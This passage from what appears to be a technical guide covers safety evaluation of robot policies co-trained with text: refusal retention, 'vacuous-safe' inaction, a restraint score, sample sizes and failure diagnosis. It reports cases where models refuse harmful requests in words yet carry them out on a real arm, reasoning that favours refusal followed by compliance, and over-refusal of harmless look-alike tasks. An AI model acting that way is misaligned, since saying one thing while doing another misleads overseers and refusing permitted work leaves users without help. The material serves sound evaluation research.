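| Manipulation success | Harmless robot tasks completed | All trials of harmless tasks |

A policy can easily score perfectly on any one of these metrics by doing badly on the others. For example, a model that refuses everything has 100% retention, and a robot that is switched off never completes a harmful task.

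### What each kind of test can miss

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in text | Whether the model still refuses in words | What the arm does |
| Harmless look-alikes in text | Whether the model refuses too much | Hesitation in the robot's movements |
| Probes | Whether activations differ between harmful and harmless requests | Whether that difference affects the policy's output |
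| Paired robot tasks | Whether the robot avoids the harm but can still do the task | Hazards that nobody built into the test |

Text tests are easy to run, but on their own they can be badly misleading. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text but none in 201 trials on a real robot. Mentioning a robot in the chat prompt doesn't reproduce the problem. Across the study's seven models, refusal rates were higher when the prompt said that the model controlled a robot (84%) than when a user asked for instructions (73%). The developer therefore has to send the requests through the real control software.

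Probes may detect vocabulary instead of harm, and a model may not refuse even when it shows clear signs of detecting harm. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, VisionReasoner-7B wrote reasoning in favour of refusing 64.5% of the requests that invited a stereotype, but its final answer located a person or object for more than 99% of them. Probes are best used after a behavioural test has shown that a policy failed, to work out why.

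### Policies that look safe because they do little

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost robot arm in three hazardous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. In the other 11 it gave up, each time because of trouble with the manipulation rather than the hazard. A tester who counted only completions would have called the robot safe in 73% of trials.

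When Grover showed the model the starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times. He suggests pairing every robot trial with this question, which helps distinguish a model that misses a danger from one that can recognise it but acts anyway.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent safety comes from inaction. Its simulated tasks are harmless, such as retrieving an object from a crowded table. The safety rules cover how the robot does them. For example, it mustn't topple anything or lift a jar before closing it. Three policies with no fine-tuning on these tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four fifths of the runs that broke no rule, the arm never touched a relevant object. The paper calls these runs vacuous-safe.

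Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations changed the outcomes for π0.5 as follows, in percent of runs:

| Outcome | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never touched a relevant object | 59 | 16 |
| Touched one and broke no rule | 19 | 66 |
| Touched one and broke a rule | 22 | 18 |

The overall violation rate hardly moved, which makes the fine-tuning look almost useless. Among runs in which the arm touched something, though, violations fell from 54% to 21%. The two rates are linked by

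$$P(\text{violation})=P(\text{touch})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{touch}),$$

or $0.41\times0.54\approx0.22$ before and $0.84\times0.21\approx0.18$ after. For SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3% even though the rate among runs with contact fell. Both rates are worth reporting. The rate given contact shows how carefully the policy handles things, and the overall rate shows how often a household would have to deal with the results.

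Other researchers have made similar corrections. *SafeManip* (2026) divides violations by the number of safety-relevant situations the robot meets. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studies agents that operate phones, adds a third outcome for agents that do nothing relevant at the decisive moment. Agents' general ability correlated strongly with avoiding this outcome (r = 0.906), so much of the apparent harmlessness in this category was probably due to incapacity.

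Counting only runs with contact doesn't work for harmful commands, because staying away from the bleach is then the right response. The evidence that the robot could have done the task has to come from the matching harmless one. For pair $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the policy completes the harmless task, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it reaches HazardArena's commit stage, just before the harm, in the harmful task. A capability-adjusted score is then

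$$\text{restraint}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose two policies are tested on 100 pairs of tasks, each with one harmful and one harmless task. Each policy reaches the commit stage in 8 harmful tasks, and completes the harmless task in all 8 of those pairs. The first policy completes 80 harmless tasks and does not reach the commit stage in 72 of the paired harmful tasks, so its restraint is 72/80, or 90%. The second completes 10 harmless tasks, so its restraint is 2/10, or 20%. Their unsafe completion rates could still be identical. OpenVLA-OFT failed whenever the instruction included a reason, so it would have no restraint score on those instructions.

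However, a robot can fail at its task and still behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies on existing simulated benchmarks against rules such as keeping contact forces below 200 newtons, not pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm and not tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Failed runs broke a rule 58% of the time and successful runs 22%, so most failures can't have been cases of the robot doing nothing.

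Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on LIBERO but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all their runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs. Counting only unsafe successes leaves out violations in failed runs. OpenVLA had the lowest rate of unsafe successes on LIBERO, at 10.8% of all runs, partly because it completed only 69.4% of its tasks. It broke a rule in 22.6% of runs, and more than half of those runs were failures.

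ManiGuard and SafeVLA-Bench use only harmless instructions, so they don't measure refusals. For a co-trained policy, they can show whether the text data led to more safety violations while the success rate held steady. The right baseline is a policy trained on robot data alone, not zero violations, because on one RoboCasa-365 task, moving something from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful run.

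### Four training runs

To measure the effect of safety dialogue, the developer needs to compare policies that differ only in their safety dialogue data. The table shows one way to set this up, with the number of samples in each training step. "Safety dialogue" means refusal conversations together with helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The retention figures are invented.

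| Policy | Robot samples | VQA samples | Safety dialogue samples | Refusal retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Robot data and VQA | 180 | 18 | 0 | 45% |
| Robot data and safety dialogue | 180 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Robot data and both | 180 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

All four policies start from the same backbone and train on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps. The developer should average each source's loss separately and give it a fixed weight. Averaging over the whole batch would reduce the weight of the robot data whenever text was added, so a fall in manipulation success might come from the averaging rather than from the text itself.

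Comparing the policy co-trained on both safety dialogue and VQA with the one co-trained only on VQA isolates the effect of safety dialogue in a realistic mixture. In this example the effect is 45 points. The difference from the robot-only policy is 90 points, but that includes performance that VQA alone preserves. Without VQA, safety dialogue adds 80 points. The smaller gain with VQA would suggest that the two sources overlap, perhaps because both keep the model able to write sentences.

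Any extra conversation might have helped, not just safety dialogue. Training a fifth policy on ordinary harmless conversations of the same length, in place of the safety dialogue, would test this.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used this approach for computer-use agents, varying the training data while keeping the number of fine-tuning steps fixed. Adding examples of handling risks safely, but no refusals, raised task success from 49.0% to 53.2% and the share of attacks avoided from 6.7% to 13.0%. Comparing only the full mixture with ordinary task data could not have separated these gains from the effect of the refusals.

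One training run per mixture isn't enough. Jang and colleagues' three hold-still policies behaved quite differently, although only the random seed had changed. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that repeated trials capture variation in how a policy performs, and that capturing variation in how it learns takes repeated training. Training four mixtures with three seeds each takes twelve runs. A developer who can't do that many should keep the three seeds and train only the VQA mixture and the mixture with both VQA and safety dialogue.

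### Keeping whole hazard types out of training

Because robot training repeats a small safety set many times, testing on the same requests mostly measures memory, and rewording them helps only a little. Suppose the safety dialogue covers poisoning but not fire:

| Test request | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|
| "Tip some bleach into the kettle." | A trained request in new words |
| "Put the dishwasher tablet in his lunchbox." | A new request about a trained hazard |
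| "Lay the tea towel over the lit burner." | An untrained hazard |

A policy that has only learned to associate bleach with refusing will pass on the first request and fail on the other two. If Jang and colleagues had tested only new wordings of vague instructions, and not requests for absent objects, their training would have looked much more successful.

The training and test sets should use different objects as well as different hazards. If a bottle of bleach appears in both the poisoning examples and the fire test, the policy may refuse because of the bottle. The harmless look-alikes should be separated in the same way. Otherwise, a policy could learn that tea towels are fine in every training example and still refuse to hang one up near a stove.

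### How many trials the comparison needs

The number of trials depends on the size of the change the developer wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates and $\bar p$ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

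independent trials. For a fall in manipulation success from 90% to 85%, $\bar p$ is 0.875 and the two square roots are 0.468 and 0.466:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96\times0.468+0.84\times0.466)^2}{0.05^2}\approx685$$

The same formula reproduces the 356 trials that *Physical AI* gives for telling 60% from 70%. It also shows how quickly the number falls for larger changes:

| Change to detect | Trials or prompts per policy |
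|---|---|
| Manipulation success falls from 90% to 85% | about 685 |
| Refusals fall from 95% to 90% | about 435 |
| Manipulation success falls from 90% to 75% | about 100 |
| Unsafe completion falls from 40% to 5% | about 22 |

Studies on real robots often run about 100 trials per condition or fewer. Chen and colleagues ran 100 per instruction on their real arm, enough to show that harmful completions had almost vanished. But if co-training lowered success from 90% to 85%, a comparison with 100 trials per policy would detect the drop only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant loss" from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that the success rate did not fall.

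Even a single success rate is imprecise at this scale. For rates near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points either way with 100 runs and about 30 with 10 runs. According to *Physical AI*, a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, so a robot that avoided harm in all 20 might still cause it in about one trial out of six. Readers often can't calculate this uncertainty themselves, because many papers omit the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated it.

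The 435 prompts take fewer resources, but to measure retention, all of them must be requests that the original backbone refused. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 45.7% of physical-harm requests, so a developer would need about 950 such requests to get 435 refusals. The grounding study's set has 164, of which the model refused about 75.

Testing four policies 685 times each takes 2,740 trials, or about 91 hours at two minutes per trial. The developer can reduce the number of trials by starting every policy from the same positions and counting only the cases in which exactly one of two policies succeeds. Jang and colleagues compare their policies this way with McNemar's test. If the old policy alone succeeds from 7.5% of starting positions and the new one alone from 2.5%, about 310 positions are enough to detect the same 5-point difference. This method doesn't reduce the number of trials if the policies'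 successes are unrelated.

A sequential test can also help by letting the developer stop once the evidence is clear. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to scores with partial credit. The developer has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary test after every few trials produces too many false alarms.

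Simulation can replace many real trials, but not for every measure. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results in twelve matched conditions, with 30 runs of each. Task success correlated strongly between the two (r = 0.91), but the rate of safety violations barely did (r = 0.09). When Sun and colleagues had their general-purpose models command gripper positions, the refusal rate was 19% in simulation and 18% on the real robot. A developer could therefore compare manipulation success and refusals mostly in simulation and save the real robot for spills, collisions and a check on the harmful tasks.

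Four policies allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing them all makes a chance finding more likely. It is better to choose the main comparison beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory. The main one here is between the VQA mixture and the mixture with both VQA and safety dialogue, on refusal retention and manipulation success.

### Tracing a bad result to its cause

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing how a robot fails as well as how often. With a co-trained policy, the pattern of results across the measures often narrows down the possible causes of a failure.

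| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests are unintelligible | Robot training erased the ability to write text | Ask ordinary image questions. If those fail too, add text data before judging refusals. |
| Image questions go well but refusals have fallen | The text data contained too few refusals, or none | Supply the first words of a refusal and see whether the model finishes it. |
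| The policy refuses trained requests but not untrained hazards | Memorisation | Compare reworded requests with new ones about the same hazard, then add more hazard types. |
| The policy refuses harmless look-alikes | Too few of them in training | Sort the refusals by object and wording to find what sets them off. |
| The policy refuses in chat but completes harmful tasks | Refusals never affected its movements | Ask the same question at the start of each robot trial, then try refusal trajectories. |
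| Unsafe completion and manipulation success are both low | The robot can't do the tasks | Calculate restraint only on pairs whose harmless task it completes. |
| The arm stays still whatever the command | Over-refusal in movement, or unfamiliar wording | Try the shortest instruction from the demonstrations, then a longer harmless one. |
| Success falls only on tasks with knives, bleach or similar objects | Refusals have spread to harmless commands | Watch whether the arm hesitates or drops things. |
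| Success falls on all tasks after adding safety dialogue | Text has too much weight in training | Average the loss within each answer, or lower the text weight. |
| The policy avoids harm from the start but not when it takes over midway | Refusal trajectories all ended early | Start some trials with the object already in the gripper. |
| Results differ widely between seeds | Unstable training | Train more seeds before changing the data. |
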